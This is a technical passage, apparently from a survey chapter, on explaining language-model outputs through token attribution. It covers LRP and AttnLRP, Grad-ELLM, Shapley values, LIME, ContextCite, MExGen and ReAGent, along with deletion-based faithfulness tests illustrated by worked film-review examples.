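Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts at the output and divides it among the parts of the network that produced it, one layer at a time, until it reaches the tokens. Researchers call the amount assigned to each part its relevance. The total at the start is the target itself, for example a logit of 8, and each layer has to pass on as much as it received. This is the conservation rule:

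Σ_i R_i (input tokens) = … = Σ_j R_j (last layer) = F

A token's score is therefore its share of the logit, and it can be negative.

Most of the calculation in a network consists of weighted sums, where each input receives relevance in proportion to its contribution:

R_i = Σ_j (z_i w_ij / z_j) R_j

Here z_i w_ij is the contribution of input i to neuron j, and z_j is the neuron's total. If two inputs contribute 3 and 1 to a neuron, for a total of 4, and the neuron has a relevance of 8, the inputs receive 6 and 2. The division becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. With contributions of 3 and −2.9, a relevance of 1 would be split into 30 and −29, so the software adds a small number to the denominator to limit the instability.

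Transformers also contain steps that are not weighted sums, and AttnLRP, the version by Achtibat and colleagues, has rules for three of them:

- **Normalisation.** LayerNorm and its relatives divide a vector by a measure of its own size. AttnLRP treats the divisor as a constant, so all the relevance passes through. A straightforward linear approximation would lose over 99% of it at this step, for the same reason that input times gradient registers almost nothing there.
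- **Products.** Attention multiplies weights by value vectors, and queries by keys. Each factor gets half the relevance of the product.
- **Softmax.** Even when all its inputs are zero, softmax gives every position an equal weight, so part of its output does not come from the inputs. AttnLRP lets this part absorb some relevance. The rule is R_i = x_i (R′_i − s_i Σ_j R′_j), where x_i is an input to the softmax, s_i the resulting weight and R′_i the relevance arriving at that weight. With inputs of 2 and 0, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. If a relevance of 1 arrives at the larger weight and none at the other, only 0.24 passes on.

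An earlier version by Ali and colleagues, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants and sends all the relevance to the value vectors. Tokens therefore get credit for the content they supply, but not for affecting the attention weights. In question answering, CP-LRP can miss the importance of the question's words, which may matter mainly because they direct attention to the right sentence.

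AttnLRP takes about as much computation as one forward and one backward pass. Arras and colleagues showed that it needs no special backward pass. They change a few steps of the forward pass so that the outputs stay the same but ordinary input-times-gradient yields the AttnLRP scores. In a product, for instance, they treat half of the result as a constant, which halves the gradient. Their version ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original software.

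One weakness of LRP is that its scores can depend on how a programmer wrote the calculation. You et al. give the example of a network that multiplies 2, 3 and 4 to get 24. If it computes (2 × 3) × 4, the half-and-half rule gives the inputs 6, 6 and 12. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), they get 12, 6 and 6. Integrated gradients from zero gives each input 8 in either case. In small networks trained on handwritten digits, the AttnLRP scores for two equivalent orders of multiplication had a correlation of 0.79. Those networks had no softmax. In a real transformer, the softmax prevents this particular reordering, so it is unclear how much the problem matters there.

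Researchers have also not settled whether relevance should flow through the attention weights. In BERT, You and colleagues found that CP-LRP agreed better than AttnLRP with the effect of masking single tokens, clearly on short reviews but barely on long ones. Achtibat and colleagues found AttnLRP more faithful on Llama 2 when they removed tokens in order of importance. *Revisiting LRP* points out that neither method assigns relevance to the positional encoding, the part of the input that represents word order.

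Conservation is less exact in practice than in the formula. Jantsch and colleagues built a related method that sends the target token's output vector backwards through the network and handles softmax as AttnLRP does. The method lost about 2.3% of the relevance in each layer. On 200 factual prompts, the normalised gap between the sum of its scores and the logit was 0.73, compared with 1.01 for input times gradient and 6.59 for the plain gradient. Anyone who wants to read an LRP score as an exact share of the logit should first check whether the scores add up to the logit.

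### Grad-ELLM, a hybrid of gradients and attention

Huang and Chan combine attention with gradients in a method called Grad-ELLM. The attention part reflects how well each token matches what the model is looking for, and the gradient part reflects whether the token's content raises the target logit. For a single output token, it works as follows:

1. Run the model and keep the query, key and value vectors of the chosen layers.
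2. In each layer, compute the gradient w of the target logit with respect to the attention output at the position that makes the prediction.
3. Compare that position's query with every token's key, and rescale the results so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. Call the result λ_i.
4. Give token i the score H_i = max(0, λ_i Σ_c w_c v_ic), where v_i is its value vector and c runs over the numbers in it.
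5. Add up the scores over the chosen layers and normalise them.

Suppose w is (0.6, −0.2). A token with the value vector (2, 1) and a λ of 0.5 scores 0.5 × (1.2 − 0.2) = 0.5. Raw attention would rank another token first because its λ is 1, the highest possible, but its value vector is (−1, 2), so the formula gives −0.6 − 0.4 = −1 and the token scores 0.

Step 3 uses the rescaling in place of the model's softmax, so the λ values are not the proportions in which the model mixed the value vectors. Huang and Chan made this change because softmax usually concentrates the weight on a few tokens, and they wanted scores spread over more of the input.

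Setting negative scores to zero also removes evidence against the output, so "lovely" in the film review would look as irrelevant as a comma. Because the method uses only the predicting position, it credits information to the position where the model picked it up. That position may be several words after the token the information came from.

Grad-ELLM users must also choose the number of layers, with no obvious default for a new task. Huang and Chan tried 1, 4, 8, 16 and 32 and kept whichever did best for each model and dataset, judged by the same measures they used to compare Grad-ELLM with other methods. This gives Grad-ELLM an advantage in the comparison. Even so, it led on average only on the measure that removes important words, and no method dominated on the measure that keeps them.

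### Running the methods on an open-weight model

The times in the table are Huang and Chan's averages for one film review on Llama-3.1-8B, with 16 steps for integrated gradients. They did not time rollout or AttnLRP.

| Method | Passes | Seconds | Negative scores | What the scores sum to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 1 forward, 1 backward | 0.63 | No | Nothing in particular |
| Input times gradient | 1 forward, 1 backward | 0.63 | Yes | Nothing in particular |
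| Integrated gradients | 1 forward and 1 backward per step | 6.45 | Yes | Change in the target from the baseline |
| Attention, last layer | 1 forward | 0.31 | No | 1 |
| Attention rollout | 1 forward | – | No | 1 |
| AttnLRP | 1 forward, 1 backward | – | Yes | Roughly the target |
| Grad-ELLM | 1 forward, 1 backward | 0.32 | No | Nothing in particular |

Inseq, a Python library for models that generate text, covers gradient saliency, input times gradient, integrated gradients and attention weights. Bau Lab's notes list GPT-2, Llama, BLOOM and T5 among the supported model families, and Huang and Chan used it in 2026 for Llama 3.1 and Mistral. The sample code in the notes sets "n_steps" to 5, with an incorrect comment that this generates five tokens. In Inseq, "n_steps" is the number of integration steps, and five is far too few.

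Inseq builds on Captum, a more general library for PyTorch models. Captum suits users who want to define their own target or baseline, but it requires more code.

The AttnLRP researchers are still actively developing LXT, software that implements the method for Llama and other models. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) describes an alternative, DynamicLRP, which applies its rules to the basic operations that PyTorch-style software records for computing gradients, so it doesn't need new code for each model design.

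Users of attention methods usually have to switch to a slower implementation to read the attention weights, because fast attention software saves memory by never storing the full table. Numerical precision seems to matter less, since Arras and colleagues found that it made almost no difference to their accuracy measures.

The baseline should change only the pieces of input that receive scores. To explain a film review's label, we would replace the review's embeddings and leave the chat template and the instruction unchanged. Sundararajan and colleagues did something similar with their translation network, setting every embedding to zero except those of the start and end markers. If the baseline also blanked out the instruction, the scores would partly explain why the model was labelling a review at all.

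Signed methods score each dimension of a token's embedding, and summing those scores preserves both the sign and completeness. Taking their norm loses both, so a word that made the output less likely can rank highest. Software may use the norm by default, so a map with no negative scores is worth checking.

When an answer has several tokens, we can add up their log probabilities and compute one gradient for the total, or compute a map for each output token and add up the maps. The results are identical with input times gradient, but not with gradient saliency. For example, if an input word has a gradient of 1 for one output token and −1 for the next, its saliency score is 0 with the first method and 2 with the second. The single gradient takes less compute and measures the word's effect on the whole answer, while separate maps show which output tokens the word affected.

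## Computing scores by removing or replacing text

Removal methods alter the text, run the model again and record how much the target changes. They don't need access to the network's internal values, so they also work with a service that returns only probabilities. With the similarity measures described earlier, they can work with a service that returns only text. They are slower than gradient methods, and a removal map of a long document can take thousands of runs.

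In the formulas below, F(x) is the target for the input x, and d is the number of input units.

### Leave-one-out

The simplest method deletes one unit, runs the model, puts the unit back and moves on to the next. Each unit's score is the resulting fall in the target:

score_i = F(x) − F(x without unit i)

This takes d + 1 runs, including one on the original text, so the nine-word film review needs 10.

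Suppose the target is the probability of "negative", which is 0.95 for the full review. If we delete only "dull" or only "boring", the probability stays at 0.95, but if we delete both, it falls to 0.5. Each word then scores 0.95 − 0.95 = 0, so the map shows zero importance for the two words that produced the label.

The zeros correctly show that removing each word alone would not change the output, but the model may still have used those words. Documents often repeat information, and if a news article names the winner of an election in the headline, the first paragraph and a photo caption, all three mentions can score close to zero. This problem also makes leave-one-out less useful as a standard for judging other methods, which is how You and colleagues used it.

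Leave-one-out counts the same effect more than once when words matter only together. Suppose a model reads the review "It was like watching paint dry" and gives "negative" a probability of 0.95 when both "paint" and "dry" are present, but 0.5 when either or both are missing. Each word scores 0.45, so the scores add up to 0.90, although deleting both words lowers the probability by only 0.45.

### Shapley values

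Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it jointly. To apply them to text, we start with all the units missing and put them back one at a time. Each unit's score is the change in the target when we put it back, averaged over every possible order.

This example assumes that the other words in the film review have no effect. If "dull" is added before "boring", it raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.95, so "dull" gets 0.45 and "boring" gets 0. In the reverse order, "boring" gets 0.45 and "dull" gets 0. Each word's Shapley value is the average over the two orders, (0.45 + 0) / 2 = 0.225.

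The general formula is

φ_i = Σ_A [ |A|! (d − |A| − 1)! / d! ] × [ F(A ∪ {i}) − F(A) ]

where A runs over every set of units that excludes unit i, |A| is the number of units in the set, and F(A) is the target when only those units are present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the units in A arrive before unit i. The values always add up to the difference between the target for the full text and the target with every unit missing, here 0.45.

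The same calculation also gives "paint" and "dry" 0.225 each, because whichever word is added first changes nothing and the second gets the full 0.45.

| Clue words | Neither | One | Both | Leave-one-out, each | Shapley value, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dull", "boring" (either is enough) | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.225 |
| "paint", "dry" (both needed) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.225 |

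A Shapley value is a share of credit, and there may be no single edit with an effect of that size. "Boring" has a Shapley value of 0.225, but deleting it doesn't change the output. The two reviews also have the same Shapley values, although their leave-one-out scores differ. When a few units have high Shapley values, it is therefore worth deleting them one at a time and then together.

The exact calculation requires a run for every combination of the d units, or 2^d runs, which is 512 for nine words and over a million for 20. SHAP, the best-known software for Shapley values, relies on approximations. A simple approximation is to average over a random sample of orders, each of which takes d + 1 runs.

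Monteiro Paes and colleagues use another approximation, L-SHAP, which removes a unit only in combination with its near neighbours. They set the neighbourhood to one or two units on each side. This takes little computation, but "dull" and "boring" are three words apart, so a word-by-word L-SHAP would never remove both together and would give each a score of 0, as leave-one-out does.

### LIME's fitted linear model

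LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, deletes random groups of units and fits a simple linear model to the results. We describe each altered text by a list z of ones and zeros, with a 1 for each unit that is present. LIME then looks for the weights w that minimise

Σ_n π(z_n) × (w·z_n − F(x_n))² + λ R(w)

Here x_n is the nth altered text, and w·z_n is the sum of the weights of the units it still contains. The function π gives more influence to texts that are closer to the original, and λR(w) is an optional penalty that keeps the weights small or limits how many are nonzero. The fitted weights are the scores. Software usually also adds a constant to the sum.

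Keeping or removing "dull" and "boring" gives four versions of the review. If all four count equally, the best linear fit is a constant of 0.6125 plus 0.225 for each word present, so LIME's scores equal the Shapley values. The fit is poor because adding a fixed amount for each word cannot represent a case where either word is enough on its own. It predicts 0.61 with neither word, 0.84 with one and 1.06 with both, and a probability cannot exceed 1.

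The scores also depend on π. If the version without either word counts a tenth as much as each of the others, the scores drop to about 0.07. If that version doesn't count at all, they drop to 0. The same word in the same model can therefore score 0, 0.07 or 0.225, depending on a setting the user may never have checked.

The user chooses the number of runs. According to Monteiro Paes and colleagues, LIME's default is in the thousands regardless of the length of the text. For each altered text, LIME deletes between one unit and the total number of units, choosing each number with equal probability, so on average about half of the original is missing.

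### ContextCite

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, adapted the linear fit to long documents. The units are usually sentences, and the target is one statement in the answer, with the preceding part of the answer held fixed. The method has four steps:

1. Draw a random subset of the sentences, keeping each with a probability of one half, and delete the rest.
2. Compute the probability p that the model would still write the statement, and convert it to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)).
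3. Repeat this n times.
4. Fit a linear model to the log-odds with LASSO, a type of regression that adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. The weights are the scores.

Log-odds can take any value, so the fit can't predict an impossible probability such as 1.06. LASSO's penalty sets most weights to exactly zero, which lets the method work with few runs of the model. In one example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues scored 98 sentences with 32 runs. Ordinary regression would have no unique solution there, because it would have more weights to find than results to fit.

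This shortcut assumes that only a few sentences matter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked that assumption on news summaries and question answering. They counted a sentence as relevant if removing it at least doubled or halved the probability of the statement, and they found few such sentences even in long documents. But they removed only one sentence at a time, so the check would miss sentences that repeat each other. If five sentences state the same fact, only one random subset in 32 leaves out all five, and a fit to 32 runs could easily miss the fact's effect.

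Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on two question-answering datasets and one news summarization dataset. They measured how far the log probability of a statement fell after they removed the top one, three or five sentences, and how well the scores predicted the effect of random removals. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, average attention weights, gradient size and semantic similarity. No method can beat leave-one-out when the test removes only one sentence, because leave-one-out measures the effect of every such removal. Attention came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did badly on Phi-3-mini.

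A sentence can cause a model to make a statement without supporting that statement. If a model misreads a sentence and writes something false, a search for supporting evidence may find nothing, while a removal method can find the sentence the model misread. Removal can also expose instructions that an attacker has planted in a document. In tests with two types of attack, ContextCite gave the planted text the highest score more than 95% of the time. These are favourable cases for removal, because one passage changes the whole answer and nothing else in the document has the same effect.

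### MExGen: from sentences to words

Monteiro Paes and colleagues designed MExGen for long inputs where the user wants to know which words or phrases mattered. It works as follows:

1. **Segment the text.** A language parser splits it into sentences, and can split those into words or into phrases of up to about ten words.
2. **Score the sentences.** MExGen can use leave-one-out, L-SHAP or C-LIME, a modified version of LIME.
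3. **Choose which sentences to split.** MExGen rescales the scores so that the lowest is −1 and the highest is 1. It then picks the sentences that are among the top k and also reach a threshold.
4. **Score again.** It splits the chosen sentences into phrases or words, leaves the others whole, and scores the mixed list.

For example, sentence scores of 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and −0.1 become 1, 0.2, −0.6 and −1. With a threshold of 1/3, which Monteiro Paes and colleagues used for a small summarisation model, MExGen would split only the first sentence. For larger models, they dropped the threshold and split the highest-scoring quarter of the sentences. In question answering, where the passages were short, they split only the highest-scoring sentence.

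C-LIME differs from LIME in two main ways. It uses about five or ten runs per unit instead of a fixed number in the thousands, and it never deletes more than two or three units at once. The altered texts therefore stay close to the original, which makes them more natural and keeps the linear fit focused on small changes. However, C-LIME rarely tests the removal of any particular pair. For example, "dull" and "boring" are only one of the 36 pairs of words in the film review.

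For an article of 40 sentences with five phrases each, scoring all 200 phrases at ten runs per unit would take 2,000 runs. MExGen would first use 400 runs to score the sentences. Splitting three of them into phrases would then leave 37 sentences and 15 phrases to score, which would take another 520 runs, for a total of 920.

This saving is risky when a document repeats information. For the larger models, Monteiro Paes and colleagues scored the sentences with leave-one-out. If two sentences state the same fact, both may score close to zero at that stage, and MExGen will then never score the smaller parts of either sentence.

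"Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models" compares MExGen with PartitionSHAP, a method from the SHAP library that groups neighbouring tokens and gives every token in a group the same score. The test deletes the highest-scoring text first, until a fifth of the tokens are gone, and records how much the output changes along the way. The table shows the area under the curve of output change against the share of tokens deleted. A higher number means the method found influential text sooner, but numbers are comparable only within a row. XSUM and CNN/DM are sets of news articles to summarise, and SQuAD consists of questions about short passages.

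| Model and dataset | PartitionSHAP | Leave-one-out | L-SHAP | C-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBART on XSUM | 9.4 | 13.1 | **13.8** | 13.6 |
| DistilBART on CNN/DM | 9.7 | 13.2 | **14.7** | 13.5 |
| Flan-UL2 on XSUM | 13.7 | 16.7 | **17.4** | 17.2 |
| Flan-UL2 on CNN/DM | **33.2** | 32.1 | 32.0 | 32.1 |
| Llama-3-8B on XSUM | 20.2 | 22.1 | 22.2 | **22.4** |
| Llama-3-8B on CNN/DM | 22.1 | 26.1 | 26.3 | **26.4** |
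| Llama-3-8B on SQuAD | 38.5 | 54.9 | **57.0** | 56.4 |
| Flan-T5-Large on SQuAD | 58.8 | 60.2 | 61.1 | **62.7** |

All three versions of MExGen beat PartitionSHAP in seven of the eight rows, although PartitionSHAP had at least as many runs. In the other row, MExGen was still ahead for the first 5% of tokens. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest that PartitionSHAP caught up because it removes larger groups of text, and so can find effects that appear only when a lot of text is missing.

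They also compared C-LIME with the version of LIME in the Captum library, giving both the same units and a similar number of runs. C-LIME did clearly better. However, they could make this comparison only for DistilBART on XSUM, because Captum's LIME needs output probabilities and did not support Flan-T5-Large.

Perhaps the most surprising result is that leave-one-out was never more than 2.5 points behind the best version of MExGen, even though it ignores all combinations. This is partly because all three versions chose sentences by leave-one-out for the larger models, so they differed only in the second round. Still, leave-one-out within MExGen's two-stage scheme seems a reasonable default for a first look at a long prompt.

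### Deleting, masking or substituting

All these scores depend on how a word is removed. Deleting it can leave an odd sentence, and the model's output may change because of the oddness as well as the loss of the word. The table shows four ways to remove "dull" from the film review.

| Method | Altered text | Effect on the input |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | A plot and boring dialogue … | Shorter, and often ungrammatical, though not here |
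| Mask | A ___ plot and boring dialogue … | Same length, but the blank may be unfamiliar to the model |
| Random word | A Tuesday plot and boring dialogue … | Real words in an unlikely order |
| Plausible word | A thin plot and boring dialogue … | Natural, but the new word has a meaning of its own |

One advantage of larger units is that deleting a whole sentence usually leaves grammatical text, although a later "she" or "this" may lose its referent. Masking suits models like BERT, which were trained to fill in blanks, but most models that generate text were not. Researchers can fine-tune a model to accept blanks, but the scores then describe the fine-tuned model and may not hold for the original.

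Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, use plausible words instead. They take them from RoBERTa, a language model that fills gaps by looking at the text on both sides. ReAGent starts with random scores and repeats these steps:

1. Pick 30% of the tokens at random and replace them with RoBERTa's predictions.
2. Measure Δp, the fall in the probability of the original next token.
3. Add log((1 + Δp) / (1 − Δp)) to the running score of every replaced token, and subtract the same amount from every token that stayed.
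4. Replace the 70% of tokens with the lowest scores. Stop if the original next token is still among the model's top three predictions.

If the probability falls from 0.6 to 0.1, for example, Δp is 0.5, so the score of each replaced token rises by 1.1 and the score of every other token falls by 1.1. One round doesn't show which of the replaced tokens caused the drop, but over many rounds the important ones build up higher scores. Softmax then turns the running scores into the final ones, and Zhao and Shan average the results of three attempts.

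ReAGent can handle redundancy because it sometimes replaces both "dull" and "boring". But the substitute can hide a word's effect. In "A dull plot and ___ dialogue, but lovely photography", the word "but" suggests that another criticism belongs in the gap. If RoBERTa supplies "flat", the label stays the same and "boring" appears unimportant.

Zhao and Shan compared ReAGent with seven other methods, including integrated gradients, attention and LIME, on six GPT and OPT models of up to 6.7 billion parameters. They averaged two measures of faithfulness by task and by model, and ReAGent had the best score in 17 of the 18 averages. Individual results varied more; for example, LIME did better than ReAGent on both measures when the smallest GPT-2 model continued biographies.

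Natural replacements may not have been the reason for this success. Zhao and Shan also tried random words, which did better than RoBERTa's on one measure for all six models and on the other for four. The clear advantage of RoBERTa's words was speed. They needed an average of 108 to 364 rounds, depending on the model, compared with 3,126 to 4,878 for random words. Zhao and Shan's tests altered embeddings directly instead of using natural text, so they are weak evidence about whether plausible words give more accurate scores. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tried filling gaps with BERT in MExGen and saw no measurable benefit over dropping the words.

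### Averaging over every possible word

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid picking a particular substitute. They try every token in the vocabulary at the position in question and weight each result by how likely the model itself considers that token there:

A_i = log [ p(r | x) / Σ_v B(v) p(r | x with v at position i) ]

Here r is the original response, and B(v) is the probability of token v given the prompt text on both sides of it. A language model only predicts forwards, so B(v) is calculated with Bayes' rule. It equals the probability of v after the preceding text, times the probability of the remaining prompt after v, divided by the sum of this product over all tokens.

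Suppose only "boring" and "clever" could fill the gap before "dialogue", with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If the model answers "negative" with a probability of 0.95 after "boring" and 0.55 after "clever", the average probability of "negative" is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.79. The score of "boring" is log(0.95 / 0.79), or about 0.18.

A word can therefore score near zero because the rest of the prompt already implied it, even if the model relied on that word. To identify such cases, Shilpika and colleagues also compute the entropy of B, which is low when only a few tokens fit. When the score is near zero, low entropy suggests that the word was predictable, while high entropy suggests that it makes no difference to the response.

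A negative score means that other likely tokens would have made the response more probable. In one prompt to a small Llama model, part of the word "Passage" had a negative score, and the model favoured a token that would fit "Sentence". The original reply was muddled, but after the researchers replaced "Passage" with "Sentence", the new reply began "The answer is 1997."

The method has no settings to tune, but it needs a model run for every token in the vocabulary at every position. Shilpika and colleagues tested it on only seven prompts and on models of up to 1.7 billion parameters. Its scores were mostly better than or close to those of LIME, ReAGent, single-token removal and two gradient methods. They suggest restricting the sum to the most likely tokens, which would require much less computation.

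### Number of runs

The table compares how many model runs each method needs for a prompt of 20 units. The L-SHAP count assumes one neighbour on each side and that runs are reused where possible.

| Method | Runs for d units | Runs for 20 units |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | d + 1 | 21 |
| Exact Shapley values | 2^d | 1,048,576 |
| L-SHAP | 4d − 4 | 76 |
| C-LIME | About 5d to 10d | 100 to 200 |
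| LIME | Set by the user | Thousands by default |
| ContextCite | Set by the user | 32 to 256 in tests |
| ReAGent | Until the stopping rule applies | Hundreds or more |
| Probabilistic attribution | d × vocabulary size | About 1 million for GPT-2 |

Most of these runs are independent, so users can process them in batches. Small scores may be noise, because graphics processors can return slightly different log probabilities for the same prompt. Running the unaltered prompt several times shows how large this noise is. With a service that returns only text, random sampling adds much more noise, which users can reduce by having the model pick its most likely token at every step.

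*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that, once trained, can score a new prompt without calling the original model. The method collects 20,000 responses from a text-only model and trains a smaller network to recognise which prompts and responses belong together. It then uses that network to train another to pick out the prompt sentences that best match a chosen sentence of the response. The paper's text-only version of LIME needs up to 1,000 calls per prompt, and at that limit, scoring 20 prompts takes as many calls as collecting the training responses.

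But the trained scorer is less faithful than LIME. Rezaee and colleagues tested both on biographies that models wrote from lists of facts. They had the model write new text from only the selected facts, and then from only the other facts, and measured how much more fully the first text implied the chosen sentence. On Llama-3.1-8B, the difference was 0.108 for the trained scorer and 0.131 for LIME. On Gemma-2-9B, it was 0.228 for the trained scorer and 0.250 for LIME. When they used token probabilities instead, LIME's lead on the Llama model was larger, with 0.421 against 0.124. Simple matching of similar strings scored higher than both, at 0.725, probably because the biographies copied much of their wording from the facts.

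Their scorer also doesn't measure how this particular output changes when a sentence is removed. It relies on patterns in the model's past responses, so it could give a high score to a sentence that fits the answer well but had no effect on it. For an output that matters, a user could check the scores by deleting the top few sentences from the prompt, singly and together, which takes a handful of model calls.

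## Testing whether the scores are right

Researchers test token-importance scores by deleting the highest-scoring words and running the model again. If those words mattered, the output should change, and it should stay about the same when they are the only words left. The result depends on how many words the tester removes, what replaces them and what counts as a large change, so inaccurate scores can pass the test and accurate ones can fail it.

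### Four measures on one review

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined the two most common measures:

comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the top words)

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(top words alone)

Here p is the probability of the model's original answer. Suppose a model gives "negative" a probability of 0.90 for the film review, and a map ranks "boring" first, "dull" second and "plot" third. The results in the table are invented.

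| Top words | Probability without them | Probability with only them |
|---|---|---|
| boring | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| boring, dull | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| boring, dull, plot | 0.25 | 0.95 |

For the top two words, comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 (higher is better) and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.96 = −0.06 (lower is better). Sufficiency is negative here because deleting everything else also deletes the praise for the photography.

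The flip rate is the share of inputs whose label changes after the deletion. If deleting the top two words flips 60 out of 100 reviews, the flip rate is 0.6. With two labels, this review flips when the probability of "negative" falls below 0.5, which takes two deletions. The flip rate can be measured even when a service returns only text, but it doesn't count a fall from 0.90 to 0.55, because the label stays the same.

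Testers average the fall in probability over several numbers of deleted words, so that the result doesn't depend on a single number. In the example, the probability has fallen by 0, 0.10, 0.60 and 0.65 after zero, one, two and three deletions, an average of 0.34. This average is the area over the perturbation curve. The area under the curve is the average of the probabilities themselves, (0.90 + 0.80 + 0.30 + 0.25) / 4 = 0.56. The two areas add up to the original probability, 0.90.

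Published numbers are easy to misread because conventions differ. Walker and Ewetz report the area under the curve, where lower is better. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) reverses sufficiency so that higher is better. DeYoung and colleagues delete the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens, while *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) uses 10% to 50% in steps of 10 percentage points, so areas with the same name may not be comparable.

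The next table shows DeYoung and colleagues' results on film reviews with a classifier built on BERT. The last column measures agreement with the words people marked as evidence, where 1 is perfect.

| Scores | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | **0.417** |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.385 |
| LIME | **0.187** | **0.093** | 0.280 |
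| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.259 |

LIME did best on both removal measures, and attention agreed best with people. LIME has an advantage in this kind of test because it computes its scores by deleting words. The other rows need to be compared with the random row. For example, on a dataset of claims to check against a text, attention had a comprehensiveness of 0.037, but random scores got 0.034, so the result is little evidence in attention's favour.

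Another check is whether the scores add up to the change in the target. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that methods with the completeness property pass this check by definition. Passing therefore doesn't show that the scores credit the right words.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Like removal scores, removal tests partly measure the model's reaction to damaged text. The damage is worst in tests of sufficiency, which may keep only the top fifth of a long review. What remains may be a string of adjectives, unlike anything the model saw in training. If a model favours one label when it has little information, that bias alone may change its prediction or keep it from changing. Fayyaz and colleagues encountered this problem when they compared scores with self-explanations.

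Madsen and colleagues argue that the problem has to be fixed during training. They count an attribution as faithful only if its scores predict the effect of an intervention to within a stated tolerance and the model was trained to handle that intervention. Their model, Steerling-8B, learns by filling in masked tokens. For each training text, the software draws a masking rate between 0 and 1 and hides each token with that probability, so the inputs range from intact text to text with every token hidden. Masking "dull" therefore gives the model a kind of input it was trained on. Madsen had earlier proposed a version of this for fine-tuning existing models.

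The remedy doesn't help someone who wants to explain an ordinary Llama model as it is. Another method, F-Fidelity, fine-tunes the model on altered inputs before testing the scores, which takes hours for each dataset. Basu and Chakraborty (2026) object in *ICE* that this tests the fine-tuned model rather than the one in use.

*Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of scoring methods in deletion tests is highly sensitive to what replaces the deleted text, so choosing a different replacement doesn't solve the problem either. In open-ended writing, Rezaee and colleagues found that removing the right sentences had a limited effect on generated biographies, because models can write plausible text from memory. Tracking the probability of the original answer instead of generating a new one should reduce this problem, though a model that already knows a fact may still give it a high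 probability.

### When a map keeps more words

Zhao and Shan, who built ReAGent, tried to soften the damage with two measures called Soft-NS and Soft-NC. They treat each token's score, between 0 and 1, as a probability. For Soft-NS, a token with a score of 0.9 keeps its embedding 90% of the time, and otherwise the software sets the embedding to zero. For Soft-NC, the same token loses its embedding 90% of the time. Both compare the model's new predictions with the old ones:

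Soft-NS = max(0, D₀ − D_keep) / D₀

Soft-NC = D_remove / D₀

D is the Hellinger distance between the two sets of next-token probabilities, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. D₀ is the distance when every embedding is zero. Higher scores are better on both measures.

Huang and Chan noticed that a map can do well simply by having high scores. Suppose two maps of a four-word text agree on the most important word, but the first gives scores of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 and the second gives 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The expected number of words kept in the Soft-NS test is the sum of the scores, which is 1.2 for the first map and 2.4 for the second. The second map therefore keeps twice as much text in the Soft-NS test and removes twice as much in the Soft-NC test, which improves its results on both.

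The effect was large on film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B. Random scores kept 80 words on average and came second of eight methods on Soft-NS, with 0.132. Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, kept 62 words and came first with 0.138. The other six kept between 8 and 21 words and scored at most 0.089.

Huang and Chan's correction raises every score to a power α, chosen separately for each map so that the average score equals a fixed target π. For a target of 0.3, the second map needs an α of about 2.7, which turns its scores into 0.75, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15. Both maps now keep 1.2 words. They repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve. The table gives averages over five datasets for models of 8 and 7 billion parameters.

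| Scores | Removing, Llama | Removing, Mistral | Keeping, Llama | Keeping, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | **0.919** | **0.520** | 0.487 | 0.454 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.887 | 0.517 | **0.505** | 0.460 |
| Input times gradient | 0.878 | 0.493 | 0.504 | **0.467** |
| Gradient saliency | 0.878 | 0.490 | 0.500 | **0.467** |
| Integrated gradients | 0.864 | 0.499 | 0.504 | 0.458 |
| Random | 0.779 | 0.499 | 0.427 | 0.365 |
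| Attention, last layer | 0.768 | 0.507 | 0.493 | 0.461 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.766 | 0.516 | 0.495 | 0.463 |
| ReAGent | 0.761 | 0.502 | 0.459 | 0.419 |

DeepLIFT compares the network's activity with its activity on a reference input, and Value Zeroing blanks out one token's internal representation at a time.

After the correction, random scores come last at keeping the right words, as they should. But on the removal measure, they still beat three methods on Llama and two on Mistral. Most methods beat random scores only when π is above about a half. Huang and Chan can't tell whether this is because the models need a lot of context or because the maps put the top words in the wrong order.

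Grad-ELLM's lead on Llama comes from a single dataset. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about passages, the removal scores range from 1.6 to 2.4, while on the other four datasets they are all below 0.9. Without BoolQ, Value Zeroing and attention lead with averages of 0.57, and Grad-ELLM drops to fourth with 0.55. ReAGent's low rank may also be misleading, because Huang and Chan stopped it after 32 rounds to save time, while Zhao and Shan's own runs had needed over 100 on average.

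A different removal test gives another ranking. Huang and Chan deleted whole tokens, 5% at a time, and recorded label flips on the three classification datasets. In this test, attention beat gradient saliency, input times gradient and integrated gradients on both models. The correction makes the soft tests fairer, but a single score from such a test is not enough to identify the best method.

### Comparison with random selections

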